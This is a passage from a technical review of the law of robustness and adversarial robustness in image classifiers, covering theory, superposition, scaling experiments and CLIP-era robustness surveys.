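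The chance that a collection of N functions contains one that fits is at most N times the chance for a single function. A fit is therefore likely only if N is at least e^(nd/L²), so ln N must be at least nd/L². A network can represent infinitely many functions, but a tiny change to its parameters barely changes its outputs, so the proof uses only a grid of parameter values. With 1,000 grid values for each of the p parameters, there are 1,000^p functions, and ln N is about 6.9p. Setting this equal to nd/L² gives L = √(nd/(6.9p)), which is the theorem's square root with the logarithmic factor, 6.9, written out.

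For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and L = 1, a given function fits the labels with probability about e^(−100,000). Each extra parameter multiplies the number of functions by 1,000, or e^6.9, so the network needs about 14,500 parameters before a fit becomes likely, even though there are only 1,000 labels. The full proof extends the argument to approximate fits. To get its error below the noise level, a function must match part of the random component of the labels, and few smooth functions do.

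This counting argument also applies to networks that engineers shrink after training. If they keep only s of a large network's p weights, the law still holds with s in place of p, apart from a factor of about the logarithm of p. That factor arises because choosing which weights to keep increases the number of possible networks. The argument also applies to distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Gwern's hope of pruning a giant robust model into a small one is subject to the same limit, unless the pruned model stops fitting the noise in its training labels.

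A weight that a network uses in many places counts as one parameter, so a convolutional network's parameter count includes its filter weights but not its far more numerous connections. Running a recurrent network for more steps increases its effective depth without adding parameters. The extra depth might still help a little, because the general bound for networks with D layers contains the factor √(nd/(Dp)), so ten times as many steps could lower the minimum Lipschitz constant by a factor of about three. That benefit almost disappears unless the layers together amplify their input enormously.

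The theorem's bound is nearly the best possible. Storing every training point and its label takes n(d + 1) numbers, which are enough to define a function that has a smooth bump of the right height at each point and is zero elsewhere. This function fits the data with a small Lipschitz constant, but it would be useless as a classifier because it outputs zero for any new input that isn't close to a training point. A network with nd parameters therefore has room for a smooth fit, but that fit may classify new inputs poorly.

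### Two applications to real images

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments, but stressed that the comparison was "highly speculative". They started with MNIST, a collection of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so taking d to be the number of pixels gives nd = 47 million parameters. But most combinations of pixels look like static rather than digits, so the relevant d is probably the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the pictures vary. They took this to be between 15 and 150, which gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters, or in round numbers 10⁶ to 10⁷.

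Mądry and his co-authors ran the experiments, adversarially training networks of several sizes on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The old rule of thumb, one parameter per example, would put the threshold at 60,000. The law comes closer, since its predicted range of 1 to 10 million overlaps with the observed one between 1 and 3 million. But the overlap is weak evidence because the predicted range is so wide, and a network with a fifth of the predicted minimum already reached about 90%. Random guessing among ten digits gives 10% accuracy, so the smallest networks may have failed to train at all, rather than fitting the data too steeply.

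The law also concerns somewhat different quantities from those Mądry and his co-authors measured. It relates error on the training examples to the Lipschitz constant, using straight-line distances. They measured accuracy on new images under attack, with a limit on the change to each pixel. Bubeck and Sellke think a version of the law also holds for per-pixel limits, but they did not prove one.

Their other example is ImageNet, which has 14 million photographs of about 200,000 numbers each. They guessed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000, and estimated that a smooth fit would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The networks that researchers had trained to be robust on ImageNet had between 10⁸ and 10⁹. This gap is the source of Gwern's claim that ImageNet models are at least a hundred times too small. For a network with 10⁹ parameters, the square root is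 between √(10¹⁰/10⁹) ≈ 3 and √(10¹¹/10⁹) = 10, so its Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 3 to 10 times what a large enough network could achieve.

Nearly everything here depends on the effective dimension:

| Effective dimension of ImageNet | Parameters needed (nd) | √(nd/p) for 10⁹ parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 40, a published estimate | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 0.7 |
| About 700 to 7,000, implied by Bubeck and Sellke's range | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ | 3 to 10 |
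| 200,000, every number in the image | 2.8 × 10¹² | 53 |

If the published estimate of 40 dimensions is right, networks with a billion parameters were already big enough in 2021. Bubeck and Sellke mention the estimate but doubt that it suits their purpose. For isoperimetry, a cluster with a small radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r², so 40 dimensions with a radius of 0.2 would count as 1,000, which is inside their range. However, the parameter counts in the table are based on all 14 million ImageNet images. Researchers usually train on a subset of about 1.3 million, which would divide every count by eleven.

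The figures also leave out the theorem's constants. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves the law again with explicit constants, which multiply the square root by ε/512. This lowers the guaranteed minimum in the ImageNet example from 10 to less than 0.02, even before the logarithmic factor. Any function that separates labels of +1 and −1 at moderate distances is already steeper than that, so the theorem as proved rules out nothing at this size. Peter did not try to make the constants sharp, and the true ones may be much more favourable. The ImageNet prediction is best read as a guess about scale inspired by the theorem, and later adversarial training of larger networks on ImageNet is a better test of it.

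### What a large network still might not do

Having enough parameters does not guarantee that a network is robust, because the kind of model also matters. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on random-feature models, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the last. In the setting they analysed, and by their measure of sensitivity, these models stay fragile at any size. A different family of models in the same work becomes robust once p reaches about nd.

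The bound applies only to a model whose training error is below the noise level, so the law sets no minimum size if training stops when the error reaches that level. Bubeck and Sellke point this out and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) as confirmation that stopping early helps. In those experiments, when adversarial training went on too long, performance under attack kept improving on the training images but got worse on new ones. This weakens the law as support for the necessity claim, because the law shows only that memorizing mislabelled pictures smoothly takes many parameters, and a robust classifier doesn't need to memorize them. Bubeck and Sellke believe that similar laws may hold without noise, but a proof would have to account for how training works as well as what a network can represent.

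The same gap makes the law a poor guide to language models. A large language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, and it usually predicts new text about as well as its training text. This suggests that it hasn't fitted much of the noise. If so, the law doesn't support Gwern's speculation that a model like GPT-3 needs 100 trillion parameters.

A Lipschitz constant also describes a function's steepest slope anywhere, including far from any real input. A function can fit the data with a very small average slope and still be very steep at a few points. The law therefore has little bearing on random corruption, which rarely moves an input to one of those points. An adversary can search for them, but only close to a real image.

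A smooth fit to the training data does not guarantee robust accuracy on new data either. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem", and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses it. The paper starts from the fact that no function can have an average squared error below σ² on new data, whereas one that has fitted the noise can do so on its training data, even under attack. Suppose that σ² is 0.04, the training error is 0.01, and an attack can shift the output by at most 0.05. The training error under attack is then at most (0.1 + 0.05)² = 0.0225, but the error on new data is at least 0.04. The smoother the function is, the larger this guaranteed gap. The paper derives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that depends on the number of examples, the dimension, the noise and the strength of the attack. The bound does not depend directly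 on the number of parameters, which would enter only with a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry.

### Data of other kinds, and newer proofs

The factor d comes from the isoperimetry assumption. If every picture in a dataset is a single shade of grey, one number describes each picture, even if it has a million pixels, and a network could learn to use only that number. Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption and proved a bound for any data that fit inside a ball of fixed size. Under their bound, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/p), so the minimum for a smooth fit falls from nd parameters to n.

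They conclude that about n parameters "may" be enough. A weaker lower bound doesn't prove this, because it has to hold for the grey pictures as well as for complicated ones, and the minimum for isoperimetric data is still nd. Their better argument is empirical. They report that models with 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and that 10⁷ to 10⁸ parameters are enough for the 10⁷ images of ImageNet. That is 20 parameters per image for CIFAR-10 and between 1 and 10 for ImageNet, whereas Bubeck and Sellke's guess for ImageNet implies about a thousand or more. How much these results conflict with that guess depends on how robust a fit has to be to count.

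Wu and colleagues also proved that, however many parameters a model has, fitting the data below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension. In a large enough data set, some close neighbours have conflicting labels, and a function that fits both must be steep between them. The effect is serious only when n is exponentially large compared with d. For MNIST, an effective dimension of 10 gives 60,000^(1/10) ≈ 3, and for ImageNet, even a dimension of 40 gives only 1.5. Where the effect does matter, they suggest training on less data or adding extra dimensions to the inputs. Leaving the noise unfitted would be another remedy.

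Three preprints from 2026 extend the law. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proves most of the original conjecture, which set no limit on the weights. The proof covers ReLU networks and others built from straight pieces, and it matches the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor. The output of a two-layer ReLU network is like a sheet of folded paper, with each unit making one crease. Creases along different lines cannot cancel each other everywhere, so a sharp crease always produces a steep slope somewhere. A smooth function can therefore have only gentle creases, however large the weights are. This lets Shmalo count possible functions instead of possible weights. Units that repeat an existing crease add nothing, so the bound depends on the number of distinct creases, not the number of units. The argument doesn't carry over to units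 with smooth curves in place of corners, and with three layers the law is false unless the weights are bounded.

Peter keeps the rate √(nd/p) while relaxing other assumptions. His results cover inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, clusters with different spreads, models with several outputs, and data in which each example depends on the one before. Some require extra conditions on the number of examples. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg and colleagues study classifiers, whose answers jump from one class to another and so have no useful Lipschitz constant. They combine the smoothness of the score behind the answer with a measure of the classifier's confidence. For a broad family of classifiers, they again find that a stable fit needs on the order of nd parameters.

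### Superposition

A separate line of research suggests a more concrete reason why small networks might be fragile. It defines a feature as a property of the input that a network represents, such as "has fur" or "is in French", and treats each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 20 units has room for 20 directions at right angles to one another. If features seldom occur together, training can fit in many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, which means that activating one feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it.

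Suppose a layer of 20 units holds 100 features, and one of them, "cat", overlaps by 0.2 with each of 80 others. An ordinary picture without a cat contains, say, three of those others at full strength, so they contribute at most 0.6 to "cat". The network can learn to ignore any "cat" signal up to 0.6. An adversary instead activates all 80 at a strength of 0.05. Each contributes 0.01, but together they contribute 0.8, and the network detects a cat. The same method works against a linear classifier.

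Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), tested the idea on very small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition explains in real networks, since adversarial examples have other good explanations.

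Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, to test the direction of causation between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. They trained 30 networks on data that varied in how often the features were present. Rarer features led to more superposition, which generally led to greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. They then trained the networks adversarially, and superposition fell. In the example they examined, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

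Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so superposition is hard to measure and harder to control. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly. They took versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths, and tried to rebuild each one's activity from a small number of features at a time. The more robust the network, the more accurately they could do this. They took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But robust networks may simply keep less information about each image, which would also make their activity easier to rebuild. The experiment also varied robustness, not superposition, so it does not show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust.

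Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used only the overlaps between features to predict which change to the input of a simple linear network would do the most damage. They then compared this prediction with the results of an ordinary gradient attack. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0, the attacks scored between 0.92 and 0.97. The theory also explains why an attack designed for one network often fools another. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike. The researchers also trained larger image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, and found that successful attacks had the structure their theory predicts.

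If superposition is a major cause, size should matter, because a wider layer can hold the same features with less overlap. Current networks are far too narrow to avoid overlap altogether. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens but an internal representation of only 4,096 dimensions. The model would have to be about 31 times as wide to give every token a direction at right angles to the rest, and it would then have very roughly a thousand times as many parameters, since the number of weights in most layers grows with the square of the width. But ordinary training may well use extra width to represent new features instead of separating existing ones. Adversarial training does seem to separate features, but Gorton and Lewis suggest that this uses up capacity, which would explain why adversarial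 training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. A larger network would have more capacity to spare.

Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. A linear classifier with one output has only one feature to represent, so nothing can interfere with it, but an adversary can easily fool it. A network wide enough to give every feature its own direction could therefore still be fragile.

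## Experiments that enlarge adversarially trained image classifiers

The theorems limit what a network of a given size can represent, but they don't show what it will learn in training. Researchers can test this by adversarially training networks of many sizes and measuring their robust accuracy. Larger networks usually do better, but increasing the parameter count severalfold often adds only one to three percentage points, and the gain depends on the amount of training data.

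Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. It has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, and the best ordinary networks classify nearly all the test pictures correctly. Researchers compare robust networks using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy against it. On CIFAR-10, the attacks may change each pixel by at most 8/255, the usual limit.

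### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the most thorough of these studies. They trained WideResNet, a convolutional network common in this field, at eight sizes from 6 to 316 million parameters. Fifty thousand images are too few for such networks, so they used image generators to make between 5 and 100 million synthetic ones, and each network trained on almost every image only once. They also varied image quality, measured by FID, a standard score for how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. A perfect match would have an FID of 0, and their sets ranged from 35.5 for the worst to 1.65 for the best.

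They then fitted a formula to the loss of the trained networks on attacked test pictures:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. For images of perfect quality, an extrapolation from the real datasets, the fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second term is the loss from having too little data, and it shrinks towards zero as D grows. E doesn't depend on N or D, so increasing them can't bring the loss below E.

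For a network with 316 million parameters trained on 100 million perfect pictures, the size term is 0.06, the data term 0.14 and the floor 0.48, which gives a loss of 0.68. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss (L) to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives about 74.5%. A network ten times larger would have a size term of 0.035 and gain about 2 points. Making the network infinitely large would add less than 5 points, while unlimited data would add almost 11. With both, accuracy would reach its maximum of 90%.

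The formula probably overestimates the robustness of very small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues left out most runs that trained networks with fewer than 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good pictures, because these networks did worse than the formula predicted. They apparently lacked the capacity to use so much data, which modestly supports the necessity claim.

With a fixed amount of training compute, using a larger network means training on fewer images. To find the best balance, Bartoldson and colleagues recorded which network size and number of images gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. For images with an FID of 1.76, the best parameter count grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.56, and the best number of images to the power 0.43. Ten times the compute therefore calls for 10^0.56 ≈ 3.6 times the parameters and 10^0.43 ≈ 2.7 times the images. The fitted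 formula gives about 3.0 and 3.3 instead. For the lowest-quality images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the extra compute should go into a larger network, because adding more poor images helps little.

Training networks of this size also takes a great deal of computation, about 7,822 × N × D operations compared with 6 × N × D for an ordinary language model. The attacks multiply the computation by nine. Most of the remaining difference comes from weight sharing, since a WideResNet uses each weight at an average of about 145 positions in a picture.

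The previous record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.7%, set by a network with 267 million parameters. The law implied that this network was too large for the amount of data it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.6%. They then trained one with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, about 300 million of them distinct. It reached 73.7% under attack and 93.7% on unaltered images.

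The smaller of the two new networks beat the old record with less than a third of the previous record holder's parameters and much the same training method. This shows that the previous record holder was not limited by having too few parameters.

### The plateau near 90%

The 90% limit is an extrapolation to perfect synthetic images. With the same constants, the limit is about 84% for the best generator in the study and about 70% for images with an FID of 14. A second formula, which handles low-quality data differently, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit for perfect images to 87%. The floor also applies to only one family of networks, one training method and one kind of attack, and another design might have a lower floor.

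Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. Their record run used about 700 million times less compute. Given the fitted constants, the best network for that much compute would have two or three trillion parameters, about as many as Kimi K3, and would train on tens of trillions of pictures. A network of that size is feasible, so the obstacle is the compute needed to attack each picture ten times during training. The estimate extrapolates more than a billion times beyond the largest run used in the fit, and a tiny error in the exponents would change it enormously. The specific figure is therefore less reliable than the broader conclusion that enlarging networks trained this way will not reach human performance.

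Accuracy might level off below 100% because the method is flawed, or because the test is flawed and alters some pictures so much that their labels no longer fit. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. OpenAI's GPT-4 and three members of the research team labelled every altered picture and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals.

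On average, the people classified 64% of the altered pictures correctly. If they had also classified correctly the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the limit from the scaling law. GPT-4 classified 44% of the altered pictures correctly.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the 727 invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle. The rest were too unclear to recognize. The same problem occurs in training, where even the weaker ten-step attack made one horse look rather like a dog. Training then penalizes the network for reasonably answering "dog".

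Three people from one laboratory are enough to show that the test contains bad pictures, since anyone can see that a picture no longer shows a horse, but they are too few to establish how accurate people are. The 90.5% is an upper estimate, because nobody checked whether the three would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly. The three also made mistakes on the originals. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the unaltered ones, which implies that perhaps a third of their errors had nothing to do with the attack.

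The attacks were also designed to fool the network rather than people, so the study measured whether the altered pictures were still recognizable, not how robust human vision is. Which pictures become unrecognizable depends on the network under attack. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that alterations designed against robust networks fool people more often than alterations designed against ordinary ones. Attacking a different network would have produced a different set of unrecognizable pictures and perhaps a different human score, so the agreement between the human score and the scaling law may well be a coincidence.

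Removing the invalid images raises the best network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid images are therefore a reason not to expect 100% accuracy on this test, but they don't explain why the best network does worse than people.

### Depth, width and the strength of training

Larger WideResNets are usually both deeper and wider, so the scaling law does not separate the effects of depth and width. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) varied the two separately in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They adversarially trained three-stage networks with every combination of seven depths per stage (343 networks), then with every combination of eight widths (512 networks). They found no substantial correlation between either depth or width and robustness. The relative sizes of the stages mattered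 more, and the best networks had a last stage about half as deep as each of the first two, and also narrower.

They then held the computation per image fixed while making the networks deeper and narrower. Robustness improved up to a point, then fell quickly. Extra depth adds steps to the forward pass, so the result slightly favours the view that the number of steps matters, though only within a range.

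Huang and colleagues also compared standard WideResNets with networks that had better proportions and redesigned building blocks. Enlarging the standard networks from 37 to 267 million parameters raised their accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.7% to 52.8%. The redesigned networks reached 54.4% with 19 million parameters, a fourteenth as many as the largest standard network, and 56.3% with 147 million.

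In both families, increasing the parameters seven or eight times added less than two points. This is a smaller gain than would be expected from Bartoldson and colleagues' law, probably because the networks in this comparison trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures. A large network gains little from its extra capacity when it trains on the same pictures a hundred times.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found a further complication with width in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* by splitting robust accuracy into two parts. A picture counts as robust if the network classifies the unaltered picture correctly and no permitted alteration changes its answer. They use the term "perturbation stability" for the share of pictures that meet the second condition, whether the answer is right or wrong.

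Adversarial training balances accuracy on unaltered pictures against stability under attack. Its loss can be written as the ordinary error plus λ times a penalty for how much an attack changes the result, so a larger λ puts more weight on stability. At the commonly used setting of λ = 6, widening a 34-layer network from a width factor of 1 to 10 raised its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.3% to 84.9% but lowered its stability from 69.3% to 67.3%. A width factor of 5 gave slightly better robust accuracy than 10, though the difference was within the noise.

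The picture changed when Wu, Chen and colleagues tuned λ for each width:

| Width factor | Best λ | Robust accuracy at λ = 6 | Robust accuracy at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 47.8% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 54.2% | 56.4% |

These figures are for a 20-step gradient attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. With the better settings, the widest network did best. Researchers had often tuned λ on a small network, where each trial takes less compute, and reused the value on a large one, which biases any comparison of sizes against the large network. The gains still shrink as width increases. Going from a width factor of 1 to 5 multiplies the parameters by about 25 and adds 7.6 points, while going from 5 to 10 multiplies them by about four and adds less than one point.

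Wu, Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They prove that the slope of the loss near an image is at most on the order of the square root of the network's width, under assumptions that keep the weights close to their starting values. An upper limit that rises with width does not show that the slope itself rises, but they also measured steeper slopes in wider networks during training.

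This does not contradict the law of robustness, which concerns only what a network can represent. A wide network can represent a smoother function, but training moves towards it only if the penalty for instability is high enough.

### More compute with the same methods

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached the most pessimistic conclusion about scaling. They adversarially trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters, and varied the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million synthetic pictures. They took the best result at each level of compute, C, and fitted a power law:

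$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01}$$

Using ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which raises 60% to 61.4%. At that rate, getting from 60% to 70% would take five million times as much compute. Electricity use grows almost in proportion to compute.

Other groups had already passed 70% by then, so the curve cannot describe the whole field. Bartoldson and colleagues' record run scored 73.7% using roughly thirty times the compute of the largest runs in this study, where the best of the 320 networks scored 60.1%. The main difference was probably data, since the record run used 300 million distinct synthetic images and this study used one million. Debenedetti and colleagues measured the return on compute when the dataset is small and fixed, and that return is very poor.

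Their own results support this. Without synthetic pictures, a network's robustness depended heavily on the loss function and on whether the researchers averaged its weights over the course of training. Adding them made those choices matter less and the network's size matter more.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published network with 266 million parameters. They followed the paper and the released code as closely as they could and got 59.9%, against a published 63.6%. The unexplained difference of 3.7 points is about three times what Huang and colleagues' standard WideResNets gained from a sevenfold increase in parameters. Researchers who compare network sizes across laboratories can therefore easily mistake a difference in technique for an effect of size. Debenedetti and colleagues also list as weaknesses that they trained each configuration only once, which left them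 no measure of random variation, and that they used a single set of low-resolution images.

The record on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Mądry and his co-authors' network to 73.7% in 2024. Some of the results along the way, with the sizes of the networks:

| Year | Parameters | Additional training pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 267 million | 1 million synthetic | 63.6% |
| 2022 | 19 million | 500,000 photographs | 63.7% |
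| 2023 | 267 million | 50 million synthetic | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 366 million | 300 million synthetic | 73.7% |

The 2022 network is one of those redesigned by Huang and colleagues. It ranked seventh on RobustBench that December, and the six networks above it each had at least 250 million more parameters. The 2021 and 2023 networks were the same size but scored seven points apart. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which reviews this work before turning to text, concludes that scale alone is not a full solution in vision.

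### Networks with a billion parameters

ImageNet is a harder test than CIFAR-10. Its standard version has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual attack limit is 4/255 per pixel, which is lower than for CIFAR-10. Until 2024, the most robust networks on ImageNet had about 200 million parameters.

In the older results, five networks of similar size (87 to 104 million parameters) scored between 48.9% and 56.3% under AutoAttack. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small changes, especially to the layers that first process the image, made a large difference. Size did help when other things stayed the same. After the same number of training samples, Swin, a type of vision transformer, scored 56.2% with 88 million parameters and 59.6% with 197 million. The larger Swin held the record among networks tested at the standard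 resolution and beyond.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, scaled adversarial training to a network with a billion parameters. Ordinary adversarial training at that size would have taken about 250 times as much computation as the previous record. They reduced this to about 12 times by splitting training into two stages. They first trained the network for a long period on shrunken images under weak attacks of one or two steps, then briefly on full-sized images under three-step attacks. They also used up to 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Since these have no class labels, they trained the network to match each attacked image to its caption.

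They tested several sizes of the standard vision transformer on data sets of different sizes. These are the robust accuracies against a 20-step attack, with approximate parameter counts:

| Network | 1.3 million pictures | 13 million | 400 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 87 million | 52.5% | | | |
| ViT-L, 300 million | 54.7% | 58.3% | 62.2% | |
| ViT-H, 630 million | 54.9% | 60.5% | | 68.2% |

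In Wang and colleagues' experiments, doubling the model size from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points when training on ImageNet's images, but 2.2 points with ten times as many images. Increasing ViT-L's training set from 1.3 million to 400 million images added 7.5 points without adding parameters. Training also lasted longer on the larger sets, which accounts for part of the gain. When ViT-L's training length was fixed, going from 1.3 million to 13 million images added 1.4 points. (Wang and colleagues list ViT-H at 304 million parameters, but that is the usual count for ViT-L.)

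The largest network, ViT-g, has 1.013 billion parameters. It classifies 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly and 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record of 59.6%. ViT-H, which has 380 million fewer parameters and was trained on the same data, matches ViT-g on unaltered pictures and scores 69.8% under attack. The extra parameters therefore added 1.2 points of robustness, and most of the improvement over the previous record had other causes.

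The networks also resisted types of attack that were not used in their training. ViT-g scored 70.4% against attacks that limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and 46.7% against attacks that limit the sum of all the changes to the pixels. The best earlier network scored 56.2% and 33.8%. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still includes ViT-H and ViT-g for comparison among the robust image encoders it tests.

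Bubeck and Sellke roughly applied the law of robustness to ImageNet and estimated that a smooth fit would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. ViT-g has 1 billion, a tenth of the lower figure. Its accuracy drops 13 percentage points under attack, which means it loses about one in six of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. The earlier record holder lost about one in four. A network far below the predicted size can evidently be fairly robust, but ViT-g is still not fully robust, so the result does not refute the prediction.

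The effect of data is harder to reconcile with the claim that the size required for robustness grows with the number of examples. By that claim, 1.3 billion images would require roughly 10¹² to 10¹³ parameters, so these networks fell further below the required size with every increase in data, yet they became more robust.

The likely explanation is that the networks never fitted the noise in the web data. Each trained on a typical web picture only about four times, and the law sets no minimum size for a network that doesn't fit the noise. They may have fitted the noise in ImageNet's labels during the final stage, when they trained on each of its pictures about 35 times. But for 1.28 million pictures the predicted minimum is only 1 to 10 billion parameters, and ViT-g is already at the bottom of that range. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the law, though it shows that robustness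 can improve a great deal without the enormous networks that the prediction seemed to require.

A better test would compare networks of 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, adversarially trained on the same pictures until both fit all the labels, including the wrong ones. Researchers had trained an ordinary vision transformer with 22 billion parameters by 2023, so size alone does not rule out this test. If the larger network turned out much smoother and more robust than the smaller one, that would support the prediction. If it gained only another point or two, as ViT-g did over ViT-H, a shortage of parameters would be a poor explanation for the remaining errors.

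## Surveys of robustness across existing image models

Adversarially training a billion-parameter network takes a lot of compute, but testing already-trained networks takes fairly little. Surveys of existing networks therefore cover a wider range of sizes and training sets than experiments do. But nobody built those networks to make a fair comparison.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 36 image models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, and two of them show why the effect of parameter count is hard to isolate. ResNet50, a design from 2015, has 26 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images. SigLIP2-SO400, from 2025, has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion images. If the newer model handles altered images better, the cause could be that it has 44 times as many parameters, was trained on 18,000 times as many images,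 takes higher-resolution input, or benefits from ten years of better training methods.

### Accuracy on the line

Networks that do well on ordinary pictures usually also do well on shifted ones, so a survey has to separate unusual robustness from general competence. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted 204 ImageNet models as points, with ordinary accuracy along the bottom and accuracy on shifted pictures up the side. For natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs, most of the points fell close to a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line. (Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so researchers usually stretch both scales near the ends to keep the line straight.)

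Suppose the line is 1.1 × ordinary accuracy − 20, in percentage points. A small network scores 70% on ordinary pictures and 57% on shifted ones, as the line predicts. A larger version scores 80% and 68%. It has gained 11 points on the shifted pictures, but its effective robustness is still zero, because the line predicts 68% for any network that scores 80% on ordinary pictures. A different kind of network scores 80% and 74%, so its effective robustness is 6 points. If enlarging this network raises its scores to 85% and 77%, the line predicts 73.5%, so its effective robustness drops to 3.5 points even though both scores have improved.

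The 11-point improvement is useful to anyone who has to classify shifted images. But the line predicts it from the gain in ordinary accuracy alone, so it is not evidence that small size makes models especially vulnerable to altered inputs.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern for many other shifts, including satellite images from new places and years. Models with different designs, training times and amounts of training data mostly lay on one line relating ordinary to shifted accuracy. Ordinary accuracy was a much poorer predictor on tissue slides from different hospitals and under some artificial corruptions. Where the pattern holds, enlarging a network in the usual way mostly improves its shifted accuracy only as much as the line predicts. The main exceptions that Taori and colleagues found among training methods used larger and more varied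 datasets, but these closed only part of the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

### Why CLIP models lay above the line

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a family of models that lay far above the line. CLIP learns from 400 million captioned pictures from the web by matching each picture to its own caption. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a red fox" and picks the closest match, so it can take the ImageNet test without training on ImageNet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared their best CLIP model with ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier that has the same accuracy on ImageNet:

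| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

Because the two models have equal baseline accuracy, the differences between the columns, which range from 6 to 51 points, approximate their differences in effective robustness.

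This CLIP model is also several times the size of ResNet-101, but size is unlikely to explain its robustness, because weaker CLIP models also lay above the line. Two with only about 60% and 63% accuracy on ordinary pictures still scored about 53% and 55% under a natural shift, well above other models of similar accuracy.

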